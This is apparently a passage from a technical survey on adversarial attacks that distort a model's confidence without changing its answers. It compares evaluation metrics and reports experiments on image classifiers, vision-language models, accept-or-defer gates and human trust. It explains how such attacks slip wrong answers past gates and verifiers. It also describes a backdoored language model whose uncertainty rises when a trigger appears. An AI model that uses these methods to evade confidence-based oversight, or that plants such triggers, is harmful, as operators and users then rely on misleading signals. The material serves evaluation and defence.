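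The weakness of the KS error is that errors in opposite directions can cancel even when they occur at very different confidence levels. After the attack in the ten-answer example, the seven right answers raise the running total to 0.35, and the three wrong ones then lower it to 0.08. The KS error is the peak, 0.35, so it doesn't reflect the overconfidence on the wrong answers at all.

The CIFAR-100 results show the same effect. After maximum miscalibration, accuracy exceeded mean confidence by 0.881 − 0.502 = 0.379, while ECE was 0.606. The difference of 0.379 is the error from underconfident bins minus the error from overconfident bins, and ECE is the sum of the two, so the underconfident bins contributed about 0.49 and the overconfident ones about 0.11. The KS error was 0.497, almost exactly the underconfident part, which is why maximum miscalibration looks hardly worse than the underconfidence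 attack on this metric (0.497 against 0.479), although the gap in ECE is larger.

The same arithmetic shows that overconfident bins still contributed about 0.06 under the underconfidence attack, and the KS error indicates that these bins were at the high end of the confidence scale. This is unexpected because the attack should have lowered confidence on every answer. It probably had little effect on some of the wrong ones. This inference requires both ECE and the KS error.

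### Brier score

Nothing cancels between items in the Brier score, because each answer contributes separately. If an attack shifts one answer's confidence from $p$ to $p+s$, that answer's contribution changes by

$$(p+s-c)^2-(p-c)^2=s^2+2s(p-c).$$

The first term is never negative, while the sign of the second depends on whether the shift moves confidence towards correctness or away from it. An oracle attacker who lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones always makes the second term positive, so the Brier score gets worse.

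An attacker without labels can base the shift only on the confidence value. If the model is also perfectly calibrated, the second term averages to zero and the expected increase in the Brier score is the mean squared shift. This is why the flattening attack on 1,000 answers worsened the Brier score while leaving ECE at zero.

The Brier score still depends on the starting error. If a model is underconfident by $d$ on average and an attack raises every confidence value by $s$, the score changes by $s^2-2sd$, so it falls when $s<2d$. ECE has the same break-even point, $s=2d$, so an overconfidence attack on an underconfident model can improve both measures.

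Squaring also gives more weight to large shifts. On a calibrated model, moving one answer by 0.3 adds as much to the expected score as moving nine answers by 0.1. This weighting may or may not match the harm. A lender who prices loans by estimated risk might well prefer nine small errors to one large one, but for a gate, a shift matters only if it moves confidence across the threshold.

For models with certified limits on their confidence, Emde and colleagues also calculate the worst Brier score, and approximate the worst ECE, that input changes up to a given size could cause.

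An evaluator can learn more from the Brier score by splitting it into two parts. The calibration part is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level. The refinement part is the uncertainty that would remain if someone corrected every confidence value to match the accuracy at its level. If $a_i$ is the accuracy among answers with the same confidence as answer $i$,

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-a_i)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i(1-a_i).$$

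For the ten-answer example, the first part rises from 0.005 to 0.418 under the attack, while the second falls from 0.20 to 0. After the attack, every answer at 0.5 is right and every answer at 0.9 is wrong, so confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but in reverse. An operator who learned how the attack worked could find all three errors by looking for high confidence. Flattening, by contrast, leaves the calibration part at zero but destroys information that no recalibration of the attacked values could recover.

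## Measuring damage to ranking and to accept-or-defer decisions

A gate works well when most right answers are above its threshold and most wrong ones below it. This depends on the order of the answers and on where the threshold falls in that order, and ECE measures neither. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of reading a language model's confidence. Their ECEs were between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to tell apart. But confidence based on the model's agreement with itself had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, which means that it separated likely right answers from likely wrong ones much better. (The comparison is rough, because each method covered a different set of questions.)

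### The risk-coverage curve

An operator can make a gate stricter or looser by moving its threshold. The risk-coverage curve shows the result of every possible choice, with the share of answers accepted (coverage) on the horizontal axis and the accepted error (selective risk) on the vertical axis. To draw it, an evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident and calculates the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on. The area under the curve, or AURC, is the average of these error rates:

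$$\text{AURC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}r_k,\qquad r_k=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bigl(1-c_{(j)}\bigr),$$

where $c_{(j)}$ is the correctness of the answer with the $j$-th highest confidence. Lower is better.

Suppose a model gives five answers with confidence 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55. The three most confident are right and the other two are wrong. An attack swaps the confidence scores of two answers, either the first and the fourth or the second and the fifth.

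| Answers accepted | Error before | Error after first and fourth change places | Error after second and fifth change places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| AURC | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Both exchanges reduce AUROC from 1 to 0.5, because each leaves the right answer with the higher confidence in three of the six pairs. AURC gets much worse when the error moves to the top, since an error there counts towards every row of the table. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) expresses this as a weight of $-\ln(1-G)$ on each error, where $G$ is the share of answers with lower confidence. An error at the 90th percentile of confidence therefore counts about 22 times as much as one at the 10th.

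AURC also depends on how many answers are wrong. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses random order as a baseline, for which the expected accepted error is the same at every coverage and AURC equals the overall error rate. The limits also follow from the error rate. In the worst order, all the wrong answers come first. If $e$ is the share of wrong answers, the accepted error is 1 up to a coverage of $e$ and then falls as $e$ divided by coverage. For a large set, this gives

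$$\text{AURC}_{\text{best}}=e+(1-e)\ln(1-e),\qquad \text{AURC}_{\text{worst}}=e\,(1-\ln e).$$

A model with a 24% error rate can have an AURC anywhere from 0.03 to 0.58, and ranking its predictions in random order gives 0.24. A confidence attack doesn't change the error rate, so it doesn't change these limits.

### Galil and El-Yaniv's experiments

Galil and El-Yaniv designed their attack to damage this ordering. They define confidence as any score $\kappa$ that puts answers in order, whether or not it is a probability. The ideal attack would reverse the order completely, so that for any two altered inputs,

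$$\kappa(\tilde{x}_1)\le\kappa(\tilde{x}_2)\iff \Pr[\hat{y}(\tilde{x}_1)\ne y_1]\le\Pr[\hat{y}(\tilde{x}_2)\ne y_2].$$

The attacker aims to give higher confidence to answers that are more likely to be wrong. They take one step that lowers confidence if the model is right and raises it if the model is wrong. If the step changes the answer, the attacker halves the step and tries again.

The main experiments tested five image classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The black-box attacker saw only the model's predicted label and used ten other ResNet-50 models to calculate the changes to the images. The limits on the change to each pixel use a colour intensity scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the worst AURC possible at each model's accuracy, calculated from the formula above.

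| Model | Accuracy | AURC, no attack | Black-box, 0.005 | Black-box, 0.05 | White-box, 0.0005 | White-box, 0.005 | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 0.070 | 0.437 | 0.457 | 0.269 | 0.555 | 0.582 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.7% | 0.069 | 0.185 | 0.301 | 0.292 | 0.553 | 0.558 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9% | 0.090 | 0.237 | 0.318 | 0.377 | 0.625 | 0.638 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.2% | 0.067 | 0.210 | 0.360 | 0.261 | 0.522 | 0.566 |
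| VGG16 | 73.5% | 0.081 | 0.208 | 0.298 | 0.362 | 0.572 | 0.617 |

Accuracy was the same in every column. The stronger white-box attack raised AURC to between 92% and 99% of its worst possible value. A user who accepted only the most confident 20% of the attacked EfficientNet's answers would have received almost nothing but errors.

The black-box attack was weaker. With a limit of 0.005, it made the order worse than random only for ResNet-50, the architecture of the attacker's models. With a limit of 0.05, it did so for all five target models. The attack therefore seems to work much better when the attacker's models share the target's architecture.

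Galil and El-Yaniv also report negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. Their Brier score sums squared errors over all classes and can reach 2, so it isn't comparable with the top-label version used so far.

| Model | NLL, no attack | NLL, black-box 0.05 | NLL, white-box 0.005 | Brier, no attack | Brier, black-box 0.05 | Brier, white-box 0.005 |
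|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.963 | 2.494 | 3.237 | 0.336 | 0.656 | 0.718 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.958 | 1.775 | 2.837 | 0.322 | 0.585 | 0.815 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1.147 | 2.148 | 3.854 | 0.386 | 0.628 | 0.789 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.945 | 2.100 | 3.392 | 0.326 | 0.585 | 0.680 |
| VGG16 | 1.065 | 1.985 | 4.000 | 0.366 | 0.602 | 0.700 |

The white-box attack increased NLL by a factor of about three or more, but only about doubled the Brier score. Which attack looks worse also depends on the measure. When the black-box limit for ResNet-50 rose from 0.005 to 0.05, AURC rose from 0.437 to 0.457, but NLL fell from 2.615 to 2.494.

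Other ways of estimating uncertainty helped only a little. A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of several separately trained models. Against the smaller white-box change, an ensemble of ten ResNet-50s had an AURC of 0.134, half that of a single model. Against the larger change, its AURC was 0.511, 92% of the worst possible value. In the black-box setting, an ensemble of five had an AURC of 0.381 when the attacker also used ResNet-50s, and 0.291 when the attacker used other architectures.

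Monte Carlo dropout runs one model many times with random parts switched off and measures how uncertain the averaged prediction is. With 30 runs, the larger white-box attack raised MobileNetV2's AURC from 0.095 to 0.623 and VGG16's from 0.086 to 0.503 when it targeted the ordinary softmax confidence. Targeting the dropout-based uncertainty did less damage, with AURCs of 0.588 and 0.434. Accuracy moved by about a tenth of a percentage point because the runs are random, so a test for unchanged labels needs some tolerance.

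SelectiveNet has a separate output that it learns to use for accepting or rejecting inputs. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked two versions trained on CIFAR-10:

| Base model | Accuracy | Share accepted | Accepted error before | After attack on the selector | After attack on softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.8% | 64.8% | 0.12% | 7.47% | 7.96% |
| VGG16 | 93.5% | 77.8% | 0.67% | 7.72% | 8.29% |

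An accepted error of about 8% is almost as high as it can go when the gate accepts 64.8% of images. The ResNet-18 version gets 5.17% of all images wrong, and if every one of those passes the gate, the accepted error is 5.17/64.8 = 7.98%. The softmax attack came within 0.02 points of that. This calculation holds the share accepted constant, but a gate that kept its old threshold could have done even worse, because it might also have rejected many right answers.

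Standard adversarial training helped EfficientNet against the smaller white-box change but not the larger one. With the smaller change, the adversarially trained model reached an AURC of 0.145, compared with 0.292 for the ordinary model. With the larger change, it reached 0.570, compared with 0.553. Galil and El-Yaniv's conclusion that such training gives no significant protection therefore holds only for the larger change.

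### How small a change is enough

The smaller white-box change, 0.0005, is about an eighth of one brightness level in an image with 256 levels per colour. It still made all five models' confidence rank their answers worse than a random order would. A confidence attack doesn't have to push an image across the boundary between two answers, and Galil and El-Yaniv point out that it partly succeeds as soon as one wrong answer gets higher confidence than one right answer. Larger changes add to the damage.

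One reason to be careful with this result is that an attacker who has to submit an ordinary image file can't make a change this small, because rounding to the nearest brightness level would erase it. The limit of 0.005 is more realistic because it is a little over one brightness level.

The other is that many images are close to a boundary, so small changes can also produce wrong answers. In the experiment, with the limit at 0.0005, the average change to an image for ResNet-50 was 0.000422, or 84% of the limit. Images whose answer changed at the full step ended up with a change of at most half the limit, so the 16% shortfall means the full step changed the answer on between 16% and 31% of the images. Nearly all of these answers must have been right before the step, since the attack pushes wrong ones away from the boundary. An attacker who let the answers change would have cut accuracy from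 76% to between roughly 45% and 60%.

So a misclassification attack could also do serious damage at this size, although not on every image. With the limit at 0.00005, a full step changed only 2% to 4% of the answers, and the confidence attack raised AURC only from 0.070 to 0.086. Galil and El-Yaniv ran no misclassification attack, so their results show that tiny changes can ruin confidence, but not that they do more harm by ruining confidence than by changing answers.

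Larger changes don't always do more damage. In the black-box attack on VGG16, the error on accepted inputs at coverages above 0.6 was higher when changes were limited to 0.005 than when they were limited to 0.05. An evaluator should therefore test several limits and publish the whole risk-coverage curve along with AURC.

### What each measure misses

The earlier example with 1,000 answers shows how the measures differ. The model has confidence 0.9 in 800 answers, of which 80 are wrong, and 0.4 in the other 200, of which 120 are wrong. The gate accepts answers above 0.7. Here are five attacks on it:

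| Attack | AUROC | AURC | Accepted error | Share deferred | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.111 | 10% | 20% | 0.160 |
| Lowering: 0.9 becomes 0.6, and 0.4 becomes 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.111 | none accepted | 100% | 0 |
| Raising: 0.4 becomes 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.111 | 20% | 0% | 0.100 |
| Nudging: the 120 wrong answers at 0.4 go to 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.116 | 22% | 8% | 0.076 |
| Reshuffling: the 80 wrong answers at 0.9 go to 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.295 | 10% | 20% | 0.160 |
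| Exchange: 120 wrong answers at 0.4 swap with 120 right ones at 0.9 | 0.375 | 0.245 | 25% | 20% | 0.040 |

(AURC assumes that ties are in random order.)

Lowering all confidence scores without changing their order leaves AUROC and AURC unchanged, even though the accept-or-defer gate then defers every answer. Raising them in the same way also leaves both metrics unchanged, but the gate then accepts every error. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) notes that AUROC stays the same under any transformation that preserves order. This makes AUROC useful for finding out whether recalibration could repair the damage, but a poor measure of what happens at the gate before recalibration.

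The evaluator must set the threshold on clean data and keep it fixed during the attack. If the evaluator moves it afterwards so that the gate again accepts 80% of the answers, attacks that lower confidence and attacks that raise it both appear harmless. With a fixed threshold, Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that a gate on a vision-language model let through up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had rejected before the attack.

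Nudging is the attack most likely to mislead an evaluator who relies on ranking measures. It more than doubles the accepted error but reduces AUROC by only 0.03, because the wrong answers move just past the threshold and stay below the right answers with confidence 0.9.

Reshuffling has the highest AURC of the five attacks, but the gate still accepts the same 800 answers. A team that works down the list from the top would be badly misled, because about 5 of the 50 most confident answers were wrong before the attack and all 50 are wrong after it.

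*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticises AURC for giving too much weight to confident errors. It proposes AUGRC, which counts accepted errors as a share of all answers instead of accepted ones. For a model with accuracy $a$,

$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC})\,a\,(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2 .$$

This gives 0.089 for reshuffling and 0.120 for the exchange, so the exchange is now the more damaging attack. But when accuracy is fixed, AUGRC depends only on AUROC, so it adds no further information about a confidence attack.

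*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, when two models have equal accuracy, one model's ROC curve is at least as good as the other's everywhere if and only if its risk-coverage curve is too. Accuracy-preserving attacks meet this condition, so AUROC (the area under the ROC curve) and AURC (the area under the risk-coverage curve) can disagree about which attack is worse only if the curves cross.

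Accepted error and the share deferred measure what the gate actually does, but neither is enough alone. Accepted error is undefined under lowering, and the share deferred doesn't change under the exchange. An evaluator who needs a single number can use the utility defined in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). With threshold $\tau$, $C$ accepted right answers, $E$ accepted wrong ones and $N$ answers in total,

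$$U=\frac{(1-\tau)\,C-\tau E}{N}.$$

With a threshold of 0.7, a right answer earns 0.3, a wrong one loses 0.7 and a deferral scores zero. The table's last column shows that under these weights lowering is the most harmful attack and reshuffling does no harm. Other weights could change this order. If deferrals also cost money, lowering is even worse, but if errors are very expensive, deferring every answer might be the least harmful outcome.

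### When people read the confidence

People's reaction to a confidence value depends on how earlier ones turned out, so they don't apply a fixed threshold. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer and a confidence value from a simulated AI system. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so participants couldn't look up the answers.

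A control group saw only questions on which the system's confidence was a good guide to its correctness. The other two groups saw five misleading questions after the first ten. For one group, the system was confident but wrong on these five, and for the other it was unsure but right.

| Group | Average gain per question after the misleading ones |
|---|---|
| Control | 5.2 cents |
| Unsure and right | 4.2 cents |
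| Confident and wrong | 4.0 cents |

Participants who had seen the confident errors bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the control group, and judged the system correctly 78% of the time instead of 89%. In a further experiment, the gain per question fell from 5.3 cents with no confident errors to 4.8 with one and 2.9 with nine. Confident errors on either mathematics or trivia questions also reduced bets on the other type, though by less than on the same type. An attacker who alters a few inputs may therefore reduce people's use of the system's answers on unaltered inputs, which measures calculated only on the attacked inputs would not show.

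However, this wasn't purely a test of confidence, because that group also saw a less accurate system. The system was right on about 70% of ordinary questions but on none of the five confident errors. The group that saw unsure but right answers is better evidence about confidence attacks, because its system was slightly more accurate than the control group's and participants still earned a fifth less.

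Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, kept accuracy constant, so their experiment is much closer to a confidence attack. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

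| Average confidence shown | Average rate at which participants adopted the AI's advice | Gain in participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

A shift of ten points in either direction removed roughly 40% of the benefit of having the AI. Overconfidence also raised the rate at which people wrongly followed bad advice from 28% to 41%. Only 29% of participants noticed that the AI was underconfident, and 26% that it was overconfident. This supports the claim that people have difficulty noticing the attack, at least for a moderate shift and a short session. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants about the miscalibration and gave feedback on every answer. About three quarters then recognised it, but they also trusted the AI's answers less, and their results didn't improve significantly.

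People can learn to correct for some distortions in an AI's confidence but have more trouble with others. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people use only an AI's confidence to guess whether it was right, with feedback after each of 50 attempts.

| Confidence shown | Correct guesses, first ten attempts | Correct guesses, last ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62% | 86% |
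| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Participants who saw confidence that was too high or too low eventually did as well as those who saw ordinary confidence. Among those who saw the order of confidence reversed, 44% failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Damage to AUROC therefore probably has a more lasting effect than a uniform shift in confidence on people who use a system repeatedly and quickly find out whether it was right. But real users often get feedback late or never, and the experiment didn't test an attack that begins after people have learned to trust the system.

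Confidence doesn't always influence people much. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to an AI's answer in a question-answering game. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI was more certain, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, recalibrated a rain forecaster and reduced its ECE from 0.089 to 0.008. Recalibration alone did not bring people's decisions closer to the forecasts, and their stated trust was about the same. Evaluators can't infer harm to readers from ECE, so they should measure what people do with the attacked confidence values.

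### Matching the measure to the use

In risk pricing, the direction of an error matters as well as its size, because overpricing and underpricing have different consequences. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports both calibration error and the signed gap between confidence and accuracy. A lender could report both for each price band, so that opposite errors in different bands don't cancel.

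| Use of confidence | Suitable measure | Attack that a poor choice of measure would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | Accepted error and share deferred, at a threshold fixed on clean data | Lowering or nudging, if the evaluator reports only AUROC |
| Ranking with time for only some cases | Error among the cases the team has time for, with AUROC for the whole list | Reshuffling, if the evaluator reports only accepted error at a gate |
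| Risk pricing | Brier score, and the signed gap between confidence and accuracy in each price band | Raising or lowering, if the evaluator reports only AUROC |
| Human reading | How often people follow wrong answers and reject right ones, and how accurate their final decisions are | A moderate shift that readers don't notice, if the evaluator only asks whether they trust the system |

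## Running the test on language and vision-language models

An evaluator can test an attack on an image classifier by holding the label fixed and comparing one set of class probabilities before and after the attack. Both steps are harder with a language model. Its answer is text, so the wording can change while the meaning stays the same, and a system that samples its answers can give different ones to the same input. A language model also has several confidence signals, and an attack that changes one may not change the others, so the evaluator has to specify which signal the attacker targets and which one the gate uses.

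### Seven signals and a fixed answer

In the strictest test so far, from August 2026, Khanmohammadi and colleagues attacked four open vision-language models with 2 to 12 billion parameters: InternVL3.5-2B, Molmo2-4B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Gemma-3-12B. They used three benchmarks of questions about photographs, GQA and VQAv2, which have mostly open questions, and POPE, which has yes-or-no questions. For each of the twelve pairs of model and benchmark, they took 1,000 questions, half of which the model had answered correctly.

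The attacker has full access to the model's internals but changes only the image, by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. The model then answers again, always choosing the most likely next token, and the new answer must match the old one byte for byte. The researchers excluded the 41 of 12,000 items whose answer changed, too few to distort the results much. If no harmful change passed the test, the item kept its original image and confidence.

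The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the twelve pairs for each signal, with an oracle attacker who targets that signal.

| Signal | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, oracle attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.57–0.83 | 0.00–0.06 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.71–0.83 | 0.00–0.10 |
| Probe at the end of the answer | 0.70–0.85 | 0.00–0.10 |
| Stability when the model's internal state is disturbed | 0.73–0.83 | 0.00–0.07 |
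| A second version of the stability measure | 0.73–0.83 | 0.00–0.09 |
| Combination of the individual signals | 0.68–0.84 | 0.00–0.09 |
| Probe tied to the answer | 0.60–0.74 | 0.00–0.52 |

The median of the seven signals was between 0.72 and 0.83 before the attack and fell to 0.09 or lower in every pair. Of the 84 individual results, 83 were below 0.5, so confidence was worse than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The signals overlap (two are versions of the same measure and one combines the others), so these results are weaker evidence than 84 independent tests would be. But the attack worked on token probabilities, probes and stability measures.

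An attacker without labels did less damage. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this on only the first two probes in the table, because the others had no separate data for deciding what counted as high confidence. AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46, with an average of 0.35, so even this attacker made both probes misleading in all twelve pairs. The two probes had averaged 0.78 before the attack, so completely reversing their confidence rankings would have given 0.22.

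### Why one result stayed above chance

The exception was the probe tied to the answer, on Molmo and POPE, with an AUROC of 0.520 under attack. Khanmohammadi and colleagues split the comparisons behind AUROC, each between a right answer and a wrong one, by whether the two answers have the same text:

$$\text{AUROC}=w\,A_{\text{same}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{different}},$$

where $w$ is the share of comparisons in which the texts match, and the two $A$ terms are the AUROCs within each group. On a yes-or-no benchmark, about half of the comparisons involve matching texts. For the exception, the formula gives 0.525 × 0.567 + 0.475 × 0.467 ≈ 0.520.

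When a correct answer and a wrong one are both "yes", the signal has to separate them using something other than their text. The attacker can prevent this if the range of confidence they can reach for one answer overlaps with the range for the other. For this probe, the ranges overlapped in only 36% of matching pairs for Molmo on POPE, but in 99.8% for InternVL on POPE, where AUROC fell to 0.002.

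This is at best a small success for the defender. The probe's AUROC was only 0.671 before the attack, and the confidence interval afterwards (0.483 to 0.557) includes 0.5, the value for random guessing.

The split suggests that an image attack can't change a signal based only on the question and the answer, because the attacker alters neither. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained such a signal, but it was too weak to be useful in a gate. They also trained probes to resist the attack, with a similar result. For Gemma on POPE, the most resistant version raised AUROC under attack from 0.061 to 0.385 but lowered it on ordinary images from 0.865 to 0.629.

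### What the gate's records would show

The researchers also simulated a gate that accepts or rejects answers based on the combined signal. They set its threshold on unaltered images so that it accepted 10% of wrong answers, then kept it fixed. The previous section reported that 84.8% of rejected wrong answers got through after the attack. That result is for InternVL on POPE, the most affected of the twelve pairs. The attack targeted token probability, and the attacker knew which answers were right.

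InternVL's answers were wrong on half of the test questions, although it normally gets 89.5% of POPE right. The next table converts the reported results to 1,000 questions at 89.5% accuracy. It assumes that wrong answers the gate already accepted stay accepted.

| | No attack | Attack on token probability | Attack on the gate's own signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 260 | 171 | 71 |
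| Wrong answers accepted | 11 | 91 | 95 |
| Share accepted | 27% | 26% | 17% |
| Accuracy of accepted answers | 96% | 65% | 43% |
| Share of deferred answers that are wrong | 13% | 2% | 1% |

The attack on token probability barely changes the share accepted, because the extra wrong answers roughly replace the right ones that the gate now rejects. An operator who watched only the reviewers' workload would miss it. Reviewers would notice that they had almost nothing left to correct, though, as with the exchange attack on 1,000 answers described earlier. (One of the paper's tables describes the 84.8% as a share of all wrong answers, not just the rejected ones. On that reading, the gate accepts 29% of answers under the attack instead of 26%, and the conclusion is the same.)

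At each benchmark's usual error rate, accepted answers were less accurate than the full set of answers in 8 of the 12 pairs under the token-probability attack. This happened in all 12 pairs when the attacker targeted the gate's own signal. In those cases, the operator would get more accurate answers by removing the gate.

Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. The attack reduced the accuracy of accepted answers at all three thresholds tested, which accepted between 10% and 53% of wrong answers on ordinary images. Averaged over the signals attacked directly, AURC rose from 0.30 to 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.5 × (1 − ln 0.5) ≈ 0.85 with half the answers wrong.

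### Holding the output distribution close to the original

The byte-for-byte test fixes the most likely token at each position but leaves the other probabilities free. The attack may therefore be changing how close the model came to giving another answer, in which case lower confidence would partly be accurate. To test this, Khanmohammadi and colleagues limited how far the whole distribution over next tokens could move. They measured the movement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

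$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)},$$

where $p(t)$ and $q(t)$ are the probabilities of token $t$ before and after the attack. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical.

With a limit of 0.2 at every position in the answer, the attack kept an average of 62% of its effect on the end-of-answer probe's AUROC, which was still below 0.5 in all twelve pairs. With a limit of 0.05, the attack kept 36% of its effect, and AUROC was back above 0.5 in eight pairs. These tests used only 100 to 150 questions per pair.

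A limit of 0.2 is fairly loose. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the attacker can lower the first to about 0.62 within this limit. A limit of 0.05 would allow a drop to about 0.78. For three of the models, 0.2 was between 22 and 68 times the divergence caused by ordinary noise of one brightness level.

The Gemma results are much better evidence that the attack can change confidence independently of the output. Gemma's distribution is so sensitive that the same noise causes a divergence of about 0.11, which makes 0.2 a tight limit. Under that limit, the attack kept 83% to 93% of its effect, but an operator comparing outputs would have had almost nothing to notice, because Gemma's sampled answers differed from the originals no more than two sets of original samples differed from each other.

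For the other three models, the sampled answers differed measurably even with the limit at 0.2, and the main attack had no limit. It therefore guarantees an unchanged answer only for systems that always choose the most likely token. An operator who samples answers might see some of them change. The attack could also affect confidence based on agreement between samples, but the main results don't include that signal.

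### When an attack on one signal misses another

The gate experiment shows how much an attack on one signal affects another. The table gives the share of previously rejected wrong answers that the gate let through after the attack, across the three benchmarks.

| Model | Attack on token probability | Attack on the gate's own signal |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 43–85% | 62–89% |
| Molmo2-4B | 11–40% | 37–51% |
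| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34–75% | 58–78% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4–10% | 22–48% |

On Gemma, an attack on token probability hardly affected the gate, but an attack on the gate's own signal let through several times as many wrong answers. An evaluator who tested only the first attack might conclude that the gate was safe, so evaluators should attack each signal in turn and record the effect on every signal. An operator might also be able to detect an attack without any labels by looking for a large gap between two signals that normally agree, if the attacker hasn't targeted both.

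Most answers in the main test were only a few tokens long. In a further test with long answers (medians of about 25 to 97 tokens, depending on the model), the signals differed more:

| Model | Token probability | Probe at the end of the question | Probe at the end of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.52 → 0.08 | 0.67 → 0.62 | 0.67 → 0.62 |
| Molmo2-4B | 0.54 → 0.18 | 0.68 → 0.43 | 0.62 → 0.43 |
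| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.55 → 0.35 | 0.70 → 0.62 | 0.62 → 0.58 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.63 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.38 | 0.60 → 0.40 |

Both probes stayed useful on InternVL and LLaVA, though they weren't very informative to begin with. The researchers couldn't explain why these two models resisted, since neither model size nor typical answer length accounted for it. Results on one-word answers therefore don't show how a chatbot that writes paragraphs would do.

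An operator can also use a separate model, called a verifier, to check whether the answer is right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this with twelve pairings of the four models, giving the attacker increasing access to the verifier.

| Attacker's access to the verifier | Verifier's mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 |
| None, with images made to fool the answering model | 0.571 |
| Sees only whether the verifier accepts the answer | 0.601 |
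| Sees the verifier's score | 0.480 |
| Has the verifier's internals | 0.287 |

The last figure probably understates the attack, because the researchers had inexact gradients for three pairings. Without those three, it was 0.223.

The second row matters most for an attacker who doesn't know about the verifier. On those images, the answering model's own signal had an AUROC of about 0.05, while the verifier was still slightly better than guessing. The two would disagree about many answers, which could reveal the attack. But a verifier that scores only 0.655 on ordinary images also disagrees with the answering model quite often on those, so an alarm based on disagreement could produce many false positives.

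### What the image attacker needs

The attacker needs access to the model's internals and control over the image, which is realistic when an operator runs a public model on images that customers upload. The attack is much harder against a closed model. Images altered to attack one model reduced that model's token-probability AUROC by 0.44 to 0.76, but reduced another model's by at most 0.05. (This test only used images made for Gemma and LLaVA.) The attacker also has to alter each image separately, because one fixed change applied to all images did barely more damage than random noise of the same size.

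The changes were small, comparable by one measure of perceptual difference to cropping two pixels from the image and resizing it, but a minority were visible on close inspection. The study includes no misclassification attack for comparison, so its results can't show which kind of attack is harder to see.

It also doesn't test adversarial-input detectors, although some of its results are relevant to them. Recompressing images as low-quality JPEGs left the attacker able to move the first probe over 38% to 76% of the original range. It also corrupted 3% to 36% of the model's answers, so a detector that compares confidence before and after compression could raise many false alarms.

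Averaging over random noise seemed to protect the end-of-answer probe from the original attack, but an attacker who accounted for the noise lowered AUROC to between 0.10 and 0.20 in every case tested.

### A model tampered with in advance

An attacker who supplies the model can build the attack into it. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) retrained four language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. When a question contains a signal chosen by the attacker, the retrained model spreads probability more evenly over the options, while its top choice is supposed to stay the same. Without the signal, the model behaves normally, so rerunning stored questions would reveal the attack only if some of them contained the signal.

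Zeng and colleagues report a success rate of 100% on three models and 97.2% on the fourth, but they count any rise in uncertainty as a success. With six options, a fall in the top option's probability from 0.90 to 0.89 would count under one of their two measures, as long as the remaining probability stayed evenly spread over the other five. A rise in uncertainty would also count if the model's answer changed. They measured accuracy separately, with and without the signal, and the training encouraged the model to keep its answers but didn't force it to. The success rate therefore doesn't measure how often confidence fell while the answer stayed the same.

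An attack that never changes the top choice preserves answers only when the system picks the most likely option. If the system instead samples from six options with nearly equal probabilities, it will give the original answer about one time in six.

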